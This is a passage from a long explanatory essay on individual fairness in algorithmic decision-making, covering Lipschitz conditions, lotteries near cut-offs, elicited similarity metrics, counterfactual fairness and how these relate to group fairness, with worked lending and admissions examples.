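The unknowns are the probabilities, and the objective is a weighted sum of them. The pairwise limits are also linear. For the log-ratio, for example, they become M(x)(a) ≤ e^(d(x, y)) × M(y)(a). The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The number of limits grows quickly, though, because 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs.

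The lender with a profit-maximising cut-off at 0.60 expects to lose 5 pence if it approves the applicant at 0.599 and gain 5 pence if it approves the one at 0.601. If L is 10, their approval chances may differ by at most 0.02. With only these two applicants, the lender's expected profit is 5 pence times the difference in their chances, so chances of 0 and 0.02, 0.49 and 0.51, or 0.98 and 1 are equally profitable.

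Which of these is best depends on the other applicants. If applicants are evenly spread around 0.60, the most profitable fair policy raises the chance of approval in a straight line from 0 at 0.55 to 1 at 0.65. The two applicants then have chances of 0.49 and 0.51. If there were four times as many applicants above 0.60 as below it, the line would instead run from about 0.533 to 0.633, and their chances would be about 0.66 and 0.68. So an applicant's chance depends partly on who else applies, even when the lender has enough money for everyone.

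Xue and colleagues find the same dependence in the general case. They also prove that the best fair policy randomises only within 1/L (here 0.1) of the original cut-off. Everyone further away gets the answer a pure profit-maximiser would give. A smaller L widens this range and reduces the lender's profit.

The same straight line works when the number of places is fixed. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) call this rule the Clipped Linear Lottery in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*. The selector slides the line left or right until the chances add up to the number of places. In their example with four candidates and two places, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. They cite a 2023 proof by Bairaktari and colleagues that no other individually fair rule picks better candidates on average when similarity is measured by estimated quality.

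The linear program sets chances only for the people in it, so a lender needs a way to set them for new applicants. One method, which Xue and colleagues use, gives a newcomer the highest chance that breaks no limit. Suppose existing applicants at 0.59 and 0.61 have chances of 0.40 and 0.60. The first applicant's chance limits a newcomer at 0.605 to 0.40 + 10 × 0.015 = 0.55, and the second's limits the newcomer to 0.60 + 10 × 0.005 = 0.65, so the newcomer gets 0.55.

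### The link to differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish facts about a database without exposing the people in it. The database's keeper randomizes each answer so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5%, so someone who sees the answer learns very little about whether a particular person is in the database.

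Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of their fairness condition. They treat each possible database as an "individual" and define the distance between two databases as ε times the number of records in which they differ. With the log-ratio as D, the Lipschitz condition is then exactly the definition of differential privacy.

The exponential mechanism, which comes from this connection, is faster than the linear program. It replaces each person with a randomly chosen substitute, who is more likely to be someone similar, and similar people have similar probabilities of getting any given substitute. But the substitutes become less like the people they replace as the number of ways people can differ grows.

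Ordinary differential privacy does not give similar candidates similar chances, because it treats any change to a record as one change, however small. Individual fairness needs a distance that shrinks as people become more alike. Goldberg and colleagues construct a selection rule that looks at one review score and mildly favours one list of winners if the score is above 1/2 and another if it is below. The rule is differentially private, but a tiny change in a score near 1/2 still makes the candidates' chances jump.

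### What happens after the policy has decided

Like privacy, fairness is also preserved under any later processing that uses only the outcomes. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorts website visitors into 66 market segments and a credit card company that chooses which card to show each segment. If the network's sorting is fair and two visitors are at distance 0.02, their chances of seeing any particular card differ by at most 0.02, however the company chooses, even if it chooses at random. The company cannot tell apart two visitors in the same segment, but if it also knows their addresses, it can, and the guarantee no longer holds.

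The guarantee also does not extend to combinations of fair policies. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that two advertisers who each bid fairly can produce an unfair result together. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids half the time to show each of them its advertisement. A grocery company bids 80% of the time for the first person and 20% of the time for the second, which is fair by its own measure because their shopping habits differ. When both companies bid, the grocery company always wins. The first person therefore sees the job advertisement with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

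Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to choose at random which advertiser gets the slot, with the same odds for everyone, and then let that advertiser's policy decide. This works for one slot that a single platform controls, but it is less clear who would coordinate separate banks. If two applicants have chances of 0.10 and 0.12 at each of five banks that decide independently, their chances of getting at least one loan are 0.41 and 0.47, so the gap between them grows from 0.02 to 0.06.

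### Equal chances and unequal results

The Lipschitz condition holds only ex ante, before the random draw, so the applicants at 0.599 and 0.601 can still get different answers. An ex post condition, as *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) defines it, would have to hold for every possible result of the draw.

A lottery does not help the lender meet an ex post version of the condition, which must hold for every possible draw. The lender could pick one draw in advance and use it as a fixed rule, and the guarantee would still hold. *Randomized Online Fair Division* proves this for rules that hand out goods one at a time, and the same reasoning applies to loans. So when applicants form an unbroken line, the lender must approve everyone or reject everyone, just as with a yes-or-no rule.

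How often the two applicants get different answers depends on how the lender makes its random draws. If it draws separately for each applicant, the probability of different answers is 0.49 × 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.5002. In nearly half of those cases, the lender approves the weaker applicant and refuses the stronger one.

The lender could instead draw one random number between 0 and 1 for everybody, and approve all applicants whose chance of approval is above it. The two applicants then get different answers only if the number falls between 0.49 and 0.51, which happens 2% of the time. But this is the same as drawing a random cut-off between 0.55 and 0.65 and applying it to everyone. Someone will fall just below the cut-off and have the same complaint as before.

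| | Fixed cut-off at 0.60 | Separate draws | One shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two applicants get different answers | always | 50.02% | 2% |
| Weaker approved, stronger refused | never | 24.01% | never |
| Approvals among 1,000 applicants spread evenly from 0.55 to 0.65 | 500 | usually 475 to 525 | anywhere from 0 to 1,000 |

The shared draw looks better for the two applicants and much worse for the lender, which can't plan its budget if it may have to fund all 1,000 borderline loans or none. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that this trade-off is general. Independent thresholds keep the number of approvals stable but can treat similar people almost as inconsistently as a coin toss for each person. A single random threshold preserves the original fairness limit, but the number of approvals varies more.

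One proposed compromise sorts people into random clusters and draws one threshold per cluster. The chance that two people land in different clusters equals the distance between them, so similar people usually share a threshold. Two applicants at distance 0.02 with chances near one half would get different answers about 3% of the time. With many clusters, the total number of approvals is also fairly stable. In the loan example, the borderline applicants would form only about two clusters, because they differ only in repayment chance. The method is more promising where people differ in many relevant ways.

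### The case for a lottery near the cut-off

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that a lottery can be fairer than always choosing the top-ranked person. They build on the philosopher John Broome, who holds that people can have claims to a scarce good and that a slightly stronger claim should not cancel a weaker one. Suppose one patient has a 0.51 chance of surviving with a donated kidney and another has a 0.49 chance. A weighted lottery gives both a chance of receiving the kidney, while always choosing the top-ranked patient gives the second none.

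The usual objection, from the philosopher Brad Hooker, is that a lottery between patients with chances of 0.99 and 0.01 could produce a very unfair result. Jain and colleagues accept this and suggest randomising only among people near the cut-off. They would not randomise criminal verdicts, because a defendant's guilt does not depend on how they compare with other defendants.

A second argument for using chance is that predictions are uncertain. This is probably the stronger argument for lending, since not everyone will accept that a borrower has a claim to a loan. A lender that can't reliably tell 0.599 from 0.601 loses very little by choosing at random. Jain and colleagues tested this on Swiss unemployment records, with places on a support programme for a quarter of the people. They gave half the places to the people the model rated most likely to stay unemployed and raffled the rest among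 people near the cut-off. The share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for a year or more dropped by only 0.8%.

Separate lotteries also make repeated rejection less likely. Even if ten lenders share a model, an applicant with a 0.49 chance of approval in each lender's own draw is refused by all ten only about once in 840 times.

Lotteries can also reduce the rewards for gaming. Suppose applicants can raise their recorded score with effort, and find it worthwhile to raise it by up to 0.05. With a fixed cut-off of 0.60, an applicant at 0.551 makes the effort and gets the loan, while one at 0.549 gives up, so the jump in outcomes moves from 0.60 to 0.55. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed cut-offs violate individual fairness in this setting, in both people's chances and the effort they spend. Drawing the cut-off at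 random restores individual fairness if the possible values are spread widely enough, and a linear program finds the most accurate way to do this. Zuo and Khalili assume that people know the drawn cut-off before deciding how much effort to make, which would rarely be true at a bank.

Research funders already run lotteries of this kind, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that surveys have found most scientists with doctorates support them. Most funders accept the best proposals, reject the worst and give everyone in the middle the same chance. This replaces one jump in probability with two, so it still violates the Lipschitz condition. Goldberg and colleagues describe a case with two awards and eight proposals in which a one-point rise in one review score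 raises a proposal's chance from 0 to 1/3. In real data from two machine learning conferences and the Swiss foundation, they found that a one-point change in a single review could shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3. The partial lottery of Jain and colleagues also violates the condition, since someone just above the raffle is certain of a place and someone just inside it has roughly an even chance.

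### The case against

People affected by algorithms mostly dislike random decisions. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 American adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree about someone. Participants chose between pairs of remedies. They picked a random outcome in 27.9% of the pairs that included one, and a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one. This may overstate the opposition to a lottery near a cut-off, because the question was about a plain random choice, not odds weighted by merit. Participants minded randomness less in decisions about rewards than in decisions about punishments.

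*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) lists objections to randomising decisions to equalise error rates between groups. One is that the people who receive random decisions are just unlucky, rather than those the model is least sure about. This objection is weaker against the straight-line policy, which randomises only for borderline applicants.

Repeat applications are a more practical problem. An applicant with a 0.49 chance of approval who can apply four times, with a fresh draw each time, gets a loan 93% of the time. To prevent this, the lender would have to store each applicant's draw and reuse it until the applicant's file changes.

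Loans may not need a lottery, because money can be divided in a way that a kidney or a job can't. In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), people rated splitting $50,000 between two loan applicants in proportion to their repayment rates as fairer than giving it all to the applicant with the higher rate. A lender could likewise offer £4,900 to the applicant at 0.599 and £5,100 to the one at 0.601. But this fails the Lipschitz condition under total variation, which treats the two amounts as entirely different actions and so puts the applicants' outcomes at the maximum distance of 1. The lender would have to limit the difference between the amounts directly.

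Even when a lottery is unavoidable, it can be too wide. Goldberg and colleagues discuss a principle called ex post validity, under which nobody should win a place while a clearly better candidate loses. Suppose the lender's estimates are accurate to within 0.03 either way, so it can tell that an applicant at 0.64 is a better risk than one at 0.56. If it uses the straight line and draws separately for each applicant, it would still approve the weaker one and refuse the stronger one 1% of the time. Narrowing the lottery to between 0.57 and 0.63 would prevent this, because no two applicants inside that range would be clearly different. This narrower lottery requires raising L from 10 to about 17, so how strict the condition should be depends on how well the lender can tell its applicants apart.

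## Deciding who counts as similar

The Lipschitz condition takes the distances between people as given, so whether a policy counts as fair depends on how those distances are set. Suppose a bank approves every man and refuses every woman. The bank complies if the similarity metric, the function that sets the distances, puts every man at distance 1 from every woman. Any policy meets the condition if the metric defines the distance between two people as the difference in how the policy treats them. At the other extreme, a metric that puts everyone at distance 0 allows only policies that treat everyone the same.

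Dwork and colleagues say that justifying the metric is one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They want it to reflect who is truly alike for the task or, where nobody knows, society's best current approximation. A regulator or a civil rights organisation could propose the metric, which would be public and open to revision. They note that many institutions already use a metric without publishing it, as when a lender compares credit scores or a college combines grades with test results. Publishing the metric would let outsiders check a policy, even if the metric relies on facts that the policy never uses.

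### Distance on chosen features

The simplest way to get a metric is to choose some features and give each a weight. A lender could use

distance = √(u × (income gap)² + v × (gap in missed payments)²),

with income in thousands of pounds. Suppose applicant A earns £30,000 and has missed no payments, B earns the same but has missed two, and C earns £36,000 and has missed none. If u and v are both 1, A is at distance 2 from B and 6 from C. If v is 16, A is at distance 8 from B and still 6 from C. So the weights decide which of the two A can demand to be treated like. Researchers often use a more general version, the Mahalanobis distance, which also has weights for combinations of features.

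This method needs input only from the person who picks the weights, and it doesn't guarantee that the weights are right. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, warn that even a simple comparison of credit scores may carry past discrimination into the metric, because the scores may be biased.

### Asking people who is similar

People can often recognise similar cases without being able to say what makes them similar. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) therefore infers the similarity metric from a "human fairness arbiter's" answers about particular people. The arbiter is a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases.

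The arbiter gets two types of question. It is fairly easy to say whether A is more like B or more like C. It is much harder to put a number on the distance between A and B, because few people are used to giving consistent numbers of this kind. Ilvento's method uses mostly easy questions:

1. Pick one applicant as a reference point.
2. Use easy questions to sort all the other applicants by their distance from the reference.
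3. Ask for the actual distance to the first and last applicants in the sorted list. If the two numbers differ by more than a chosen margin, split the list in half and repeat.
4. Estimate the distance between any two applicants as the difference between their distances from the reference.

If B is 0.2 from the reference and C is 0.5 from it, the method estimates the distance between B and C as 0.3. The true distance can't be smaller, because then the path from the reference to C through B would be shorter than 0.5. So the method never overestimates a distance by more than the margin. An underestimate only makes the Lipschitz condition stricter, so a policy that is fair under the estimated metric is also fair under the arbiter's metric, to within the margin.

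Underestimates can still force the policy to treat dissimilar applicants alike. Two applicants who are both 0.4 from the reference get an estimated distance of zero, so the policy has to give them the same chance, even though they may be as much as 0.8 apart. Adding more reference applicants helps because the method can then use the largest estimate for each pair.

The number of questions can become very large, however. Sorting 1,000 applicants takes up to about 10,000 easy questions for each reference. The number of randomly chosen references needed depends on how closely people cluster. If a typical applicant has 4% of the others close by, Ilvento's formula gives about 155 references for 95% confidence of good coverage. That makes about 1.5 million questions, three times the number of pairs. Ilvento calls these guarantees conservative and expects shortcuts based on the metric's structure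 to be more practical.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, drop the hard questions altogether and allow the experts to make mistakes. They assume that the chance of an expert calling B more similar to A than C is

1 / (1 + e^−(d(A, C)² − d(A, B)²)).

If the two squared distances differ by 2, the expert picks the closer person 88% of the time. If they differ by 0.1, that falls to 52%. The algorithm makes a rough first estimate of the distances, then adjusts the weights in small steps to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Olson and colleagues prove that the estimated weights approach the true weights as the number of people grows, provided the experts do judge similarity by a Mahalanobis distance.

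They tested this on artificial data and on real records about employment, credit card defaults and diabetes. Each time, they invented a "true" metric, simulated the experts' answers and trained a classifier to be fair under the metric they recovered. The classifier's measured fairness under the recovered and true metrics differed by less than 1%. But the simulated experts made errors exactly as the algorithm assumes, and they answered many questions, more than 400,000 for an artificial dataset of 120 people.

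Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asked ten annotators about 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS records. For each pair, they answered the question "Should a risk assessment system treat these two defendants similarly?" The cards describing the defendants showed age, sex, charge and criminal history but not race, although the task heading named the population. Agreement among the annotators was 0.55 for Black defendants and 0.51 for white defendants, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Shah then fitted a Mahalanobis distance for each population to the majority answers.

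That level of agreement is a problem for Ilvento's method, which in its main form assumes either one arbiter or several who agree about everything. For small disagreements, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives. One arbiter who considers two people alike can then stop the policy from treating them differently, and each new arbiter restricts the policy further.

An example from Shah shows how much further scores may have to move to satisfy two panels instead of one. Four people have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel considers the first two alike and the last two alike, while another considers the middle two alike. Both panels allow similar people's scores to differ by at most 1/6. To satisfy either panel alone, no score has to move by more than 1/12. To satisfy both, at least one score has to move by 1/4 or more, three times as far. Keeping the largest move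 to 1/4 gives scores of 1/4, 5/12, 7/12 and 3/4. With n people, the largest move can be up to n − 1 times as far as for one panel alone.

When arbiters strongly disagree, Ilvento wants them to discuss the case, since they may have different expertise or society may have no settled view. Ilvento would worry about a process that never produced disagreement. The arbiters may also need facts that are not in the file, such as whether a student missed a year of school because of illness or a suspension.

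Ilvento leaves open who should choose the arbiters, and whether historically disadvantaged groups should appoint some of them. Building a separate metric from each arbiter's answers would help, because an institution could then replace one arbiter without starting again.

### Working from a few comparisons

A panel can judge only a small share of the pairs in a large population. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum propose that specialists such as social scientists, statisticians and ethicists score a random sample of pairs. No sample can protect every pair of people without further assumptions about the metric, since two people outside it might be identical and nothing in the panel's answers would reveal that. Kim and colleagues therefore guarantee something weaker. They choose a large collection of sets of pairs and require, for every set in it,

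average of |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ average of d(x, y) + τ,

where f is the policy's score and τ is a small allowance. The collection might contain every set that a short combination of recorded features can pick out, such as all pairs of a woman under 30 and a man under 30.

They illustrate this with a steakhouse whose owners want to keep out a certain group. The owners show their advertisement only to the vegetarians in that group and to an equal proportion of everyone else, chosen at random. Overall, the two groups see the advertisement at the same rate, so comparing them as wholes finds no difference. The scheme fails if the collection also includes a comparison of meat-eaters inside the group with meat-eaters outside it.

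The panel must make roughly twice as many judgements to protect a million sets as to protect a thousand, and four times as many if τ is halved. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. But limiting the average difference within a set still allows unfairness to individuals. If a set contains 100 pairs, each 0.1 apart, a policy can treat 90 of them identically and give opposite decisions within the other ten, and the average difference is still 0.1.

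*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) tries to guess the missing similarities in networks, such as the users of a website and the links between them, where an expert has marked only some pairs as similar. It first trains a model with a penalty for treating the marked pairs differently. A second model then uses the results to predict which other pairs are similar, and the most likely ones are added to the list. Both steps are then repeated with the longer list.

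The second model does not count unmarked pairs as dissimilar, because the expert may never have looked at them. It also adds some pairs at random, because it would otherwise keep adding pairs among the people the expert had already marked. In tests on six real networks, Salganik and colleagues found that the procedure consistently improved individual fairness and kept classification accuracy high. The procedure guarantees nothing for any particular pair, and some of the random pairs will be people who are not alike. That risk seems acceptable for recommending music, but a lender would have to explain to an applicant why the system had guessed that they were similar to someone else.

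### How close is close enough

Many audits count two people as similar if their distance is below some limit, then check whether the gap in their scores is within a tolerance, instead of using the full Lipschitz condition. Someone has to choose the tolerance too, and Shah also asked people about this. Thirty Black and thirty white respondents each saw 200 pairs of similar defendants from the corresponding population, with a risk score for each defendant, and said whether the difference in scores was acceptable.

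For each respondent, Shah estimated the gap at which they would accept half of the differences. The median was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents. Black respondents may have been stricter, but the evidence is weak. A second way of summarising the answers gave medians of 0.035 and 0.060, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two panels also judged different defendants, so a real difference could come from the cases instead of the respondents. Individuals varied much more than the medians did. On the second measure, the middle half of white respondents ranged from 0.035 to 0.178.

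The choice of tolerance affects the model. When Shah trained a model with a tolerance of 0.10 for both populations, 22.1% of similar pairs had scores that differed by more than the respondents' median tolerances. Training with those medians instead cut the share to 3.4% and lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 67.2%. The features in this test differed slightly from those on the annotators' cards, so the metric was not quite the one they had endorsed.

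Shah also found an easy way to pass the test by moving each of the first model's scores nine-tenths of the way towards 0.5, so that 0.9 became 0.54 and 0.1 became 0.46. No similar pair in the test then exceeded the tolerance, and accuracy stayed at 68.1% because every score remained on the same side of 0.5. A court that detained everyone above 0.5 would detain the same people as before. But the scores had become almost useless as probabilities. Their average squared error rose from 0.211 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 that would result from giving everyone 0.5. A tolerance on scores therefore has to come with a check on the decisions, or a developer can meet it without changing how anyone is treated.

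Audits of different models can become impossible to compare if nobody fixes the tolerance in advance. Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, found that it is common to calculate the tolerance from the distances between cases inside each model. A model that spreads cases further apart then gets a looser tolerance and looks fairer, even if its predictions are no more consistent. On MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, the tolerances set this way ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. A gap of 0.35 between two predictions would pass under the loosest tolerance but fail under the strictest.

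Ding and colleagues' remedy is to choose one tolerance from reference data and apply it to every model. On eICU, a second hospital database, this moved one training method from last place among seven to first. But the top three methods had bias scores of 0.300, 0.307 and 0.307, and these differences are about as large as the variation between the three runs of each method. The audit also compared predictions for different tasks, such as one patient's risk of death and another's length of stay, so it is only indirect evidence about two people facing the same decision. Still, the flaw they identify would affect any audit in which the tolerance depends on the model being tested.

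### The same person in a different group

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if their race, gender or other sensitive attribute had been different. It treats each person as being at distance 0 from this counterfactual version of themselves, but sets no limit on how differently two different people can be treated. A lender can therefore satisfy it while approving an applicant who scores 0.601 and refusing one who scores 0.599.

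The counterpart with a different sensitive attribute is hypothetical, so someone has to work out what their file would contain. This requires a causal model, a set of equations for how the attribute affects everything else on record. Deleting the attribute is not enough, because its effects remain in the other entries.

*Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to policies that make repeated decisions about the same person. Its example is PowerED, a 12-week trial for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a learned policy gave every patient in one arm of the trial a recorded call of under five minutes, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute live call with a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, and the policy chose based on the pain and opioid use that patients had reported the week before.

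Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions despite being more sensitive to pain. A policy that takes those reports at face value may give Hispanic patients fewer live calls, even if it has no information about ethnicity.

The correction for a single decision has three steps. Suppose patients in one group report an average pain of 5 out of 10, patients in a second group report an average of 4, and one patient in the second group reports 6.

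1. Work out what is particular to the patient, who is 2 points above their own group's average.
2. Switch the group in the model.
3. Add the 2 points to the other group's average, which gives the counterpart a report of 7.

A fair policy must give someone in the second group who reports a 6 the same chance of a live call as someone in the first group who reports a 7. It can do this by basing the decision on the 2 points alone. Over 12 weeks the calculation is harder, because ethnicity affects the first week's report, the report affects the call, and the call affects the next week's report. Wang and colleagues estimate the counterpart's record step by step, then feed the processed data to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. They prove that, with enough data, the resulting policy is close to counterfactually fair and close to the best such policy. In their analysis of the PowerED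 data, the method greatly improved fair access to counselling.

The proof assumes that each person's effect is the group's effect plus a personal component, as in the example. It also assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both the past decisions and their results, which holds for PowerED because the trial's policy used only recorded information.

A harder problem is working out why the groups report different levels of pain. The correction is right if members of the second group understate their pain, but if they really are in less pain, it gives them counselling that patients in more pain could have had. Counterfactual fairness removes the effect of the attribute in both cases, so anyone who adopts it must accept that no effect of ethnicity on the record should influence the decision.

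### Equal actions and equal outcomes

Wang and colleagues equalise access to a live call, but the call may not help everyone equally. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate two requirements in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*. Action fairness means that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of each action, whatever their group, and outcome fairness means that they can expect equally good results. In data from a government training programme for entrepreneurs, they found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to secure an internship. They suggest that such programmes can admit people equally and still fail those who lack transport or have to care for relatives.

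Whether a policy can satisfy both requirements depends on how each group responds to each action. In an invented example, the figures are the chances of finding a job for people with identical files:

| | Group 1, trained | Group 1, untrained | Group 2, trained | Group 2, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Case B | 60% | 30% | 50% | 20% |

In case A, group 1 does better than group 2 with training and worse without it. If the programme trains half of each group, both groups have a 40% chance of a job, so the policy is fair in both senses. In case B, group 1 does better than group 2 with or without training, so training both groups at the same rate can't give them equal results. To equalise outcomes at the highest possible level, the programme has to train everyone in group 2 but only two-thirds of group 1, which gives both groups a 50% chance of a job.

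If there is a place for everyone, outcome fairness seems perverse here, because it lowers group 1's chances from 60% to 50% without helping group 2. The case for it is stronger when places are scarce, since a place taken from one group can then go to the other.

Bian and colleagues treat the choice as a trade-off. They look for policies that cannot reduce one type of unfairness without increasing the other, then choose one with a high reward for the decision-maker. They report that their method did better than its competitors on both types of fairness, with a modest loss of revenue, on the training data and on Belgian car insurance records. In the insurance case, they treated the company's revenue and the customers' welfare as separate quantities. That seems right, because an insurer can charge two customers the same premium and still be slower to pay one of them.

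### The same exam score from different schools

Reasonable people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the metric. Suppose a university has 120 places for 300 applicants. A hundred of them went to well-funded schools and scored 70 in the entrance exam. Another hundred also scored 70, but their schools often had no teacher for the subject. The last hundred went to well-funded schools and scored 76.

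One member of the admissions committee wants to measure the distance between applicants by exam score. Another wants to add six points to the scores of applicants from the poorly funded schools before measuring. Dwork and colleagues mention that some American colleges have adjusted disadvantaged students' test scores in a similar way. Both members agree that two applicants' chances of admission may differ by at most 0.05 per point of distance, and that the university should favour higher scores as far as this limit allows.

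| Applicants (100 of each) | Places, exam-score metric | Places, adjusted metric | Places if both metrics apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, well-funded school | 30 | 20 | 40 |
| 70, poorly funded school | 30 | 50 | 40 |
| 76, well-funded school | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Each policy is individually fair under its own metric and clearly unfair under the other. Under the exam-score policy, an applicant from a poorly funded school can object that they would have scored 76 with a proper teacher, yet they have half the chance of admission of applicants who did score 76. Under the adjusted policy, an applicant who scored 70 at a well-funded school can object that others with the same score are two and a half times as likely to get in.

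A compromise that respects both metrics has to ignore the exam scores. The first metric requires equal chances for the two groups with 70, and the second requires equal chances for the second and third groups. All 300 applicants must therefore enter the same lottery.

Counterfactual fairness leads to the same conflict. Bian and colleagues describe Nancy, a university applicant with a score of 59 who, according to a causal model, would have scored 50 as a man. Action fairness gives Nancy the same chance as a man with 59, while counterfactual fairness gives her the same chance as a man with 50. If the nine-point gap applies to everyone, a policy that satisfies both must give scores of 59, 50, 41 and so on the same chance. If a higher score also never lowers an applicant's chance, every applicant must have the same chance.

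The university can settle part of the dispute by checking how past students did in their degrees. If those who scored 70 at poorly funded schools did as well as those who scored 76 elsewhere, the six points correct a flaw in the exam as a measure of promise. If they did no better than other students with 70, the university needs another reason for the adjustment, such as making up for a disadvantage that was not the applicants' fault, and degree results can't show whether it owes them that.

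## Individual fairness and group fairness

An admissions committee that adds six points to the score of every applicant from a poorly funded school is adjusting scores by group, even if it then compares applicants one by one. Group fairness concerns only the totals for each group, not comparisons between individuals, so anyone with the records can check it without a similarity metric. A policy that treats similar people similarly can still leave a wide gap between groups.

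### Equal rates, unequal treatment

Statistical parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group. Equal opportunity requires the same rate only among people who would turn out well, such as borrowers who would repay. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, write both as limits on a gap, with a small tolerance ε:

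- statistical parity: |P(approve | group A) − P(approve | group B)| ≤ ε
- equal opportunity: |P(approve | group A, would repay) − P(approve | group B, would repay)| ≤ ε

A lender can check statistical parity by comparing approval rates across groups. Equal opportunity is harder to check, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, whose chances of repaying run from 1% to 100% in steps of one point. The lender approves the 20 best applicants in group A and the 20 worst in group B. Statistical parity holds exactly, because the lender approves 20% of each group. But in group B an applicant with a 99% chance of repaying is refused, while one with a 2% chance gets a loan. About 18 of the 20 borrowers in group A will repay, compared with about 2 of the 20 in group B.

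Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the lender can later cite the defaults as a reason to stop lending to group B. They mention firms that interviewed enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but took less care to invite the strongest ones. Poor selection can also happen without malice. In another example, the most talented students in one culture go into engineering and the less talented go into finance, while the pattern is reversed in the rest of the population. An employer who doesn't know this and looks for talent in finance will pick the less talented students from that culture, even though it hires from the culture at the rate group fairness requires.

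Each group has about 50 applicants who would repay. The lender approves 36% of them in group A but only 4% in group B, which violates equal opportunity. It could equalize these rates with a lottery that gives every applicant in group B a 36% chance of approval. But an applicant with a 99% chance of repaying would then be certain to get a loan in group A and would probably not get one in group B.

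Group totals can also hide differences between subgroups. Bian and You note that most group measures handle only one sensitive attribute with two values. Suppose a lender approves 10 of 50 Black women, 30 of 50 white women, 30 of 50 Black men and 10 of 50 white men. Women, men, Black applicants and white applicants each have a 40% approval rate.

### Similar treatment, unequal rates

Suppose applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.80 in group A and from 0.40 to 0.70 in group B, so everyone in group B has a counterpart in group A who scores 0.10 higher. The lender uses the straight-line policy, under which the chance of approval rises from 0 at a score of 0.55 to 1 at 0.65. This policy ignores group membership and is individually fair with L = 10. It approves 67% of group A and 33% of group B.

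Dwork and colleagues worked out how large such a gap can get. Their answer uses the Earthmover distance, which treats each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible applicants. Reshaping one pile into the other takes work, and the work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. If each pile weighs 1, the Earthmover distance is the least work that does the job:

minimum of Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y),

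where h(x, y) is the share of earth that goes from x to y.

"Fairness Through Awareness" proves that no individually fair policy can produce a gap in approval rates larger than the Earthmover distance between the groups. Suppose each member of one group is paired with a member of the other. The chances of approval within a pair differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the group averages differ by at most the average distance over all pairs. This is true of any pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance, and that smallest average is the Earthmover distance.

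"Fairness Through Awareness" also proves that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some individually fair policy produces a gap between the groups exactly as large as the Earthmover distance between them. The Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees near-parity if and only if that distance is small.

The pairing of groups A and B with the smallest average score difference matches each applicant with someone whose score differs by 0.10. If approval chances may change by at most 2 per unit of score (L = 2), the groups' approval rates can differ by at most 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. A policy that reaches this limit gives applicants who score 0.40 no chance of approval and raises the chance steadily to 0.80 for those who score 0.80, so it approves half of group A and 30% of group B. With L = 10, the limit is 10 × 0.10 = 1, which allows any difference in approval rates. A stricter condition narrows the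 possible gap between groups but also makes it harder for the lender to favour good borrowers over bad ones.

Equal average scores are not enough to make two groups close. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.60, while half of another group scores 0.50 and half scores 0.70. With L = 10, a lender may refuse everyone at 0.50 and approve everyone at 0.60 or above, which gives approval rates of 100% for the first group and 50% for the second.

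The exact result holds when total variation measures the difference in treatment. If the stricter log-ratio is used instead, the Earthmover distance is still an upper bound on the gap, but Dwork and colleagues left open how large the gap can actually be.

### Fair affirmative action

When two groups are far apart, a decision-maker who wants both parity and individual fairness may have to treat everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues show this with an advertiser who has two loan offers, one on better terms. With 1,000 people, their example comes out as follows:

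| | Minority | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 90 | 90 |
| High credit score | 10 | 810 |

People with similar credit scores are very close in the metric, and high and low scorers are very far apart. If the advertiser shows the better offer only to people with high scores, 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority see it. To equalise these rates while treating people with similar credit alike, the advertiser has to give low and high scorers the same chance of seeing the better offer.

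Leaving the gap in place is also risky, because the Lipschitz condition would allow an advertiser who dislikes the minority to replace the worse offer with an openly hostile message. That message would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority.

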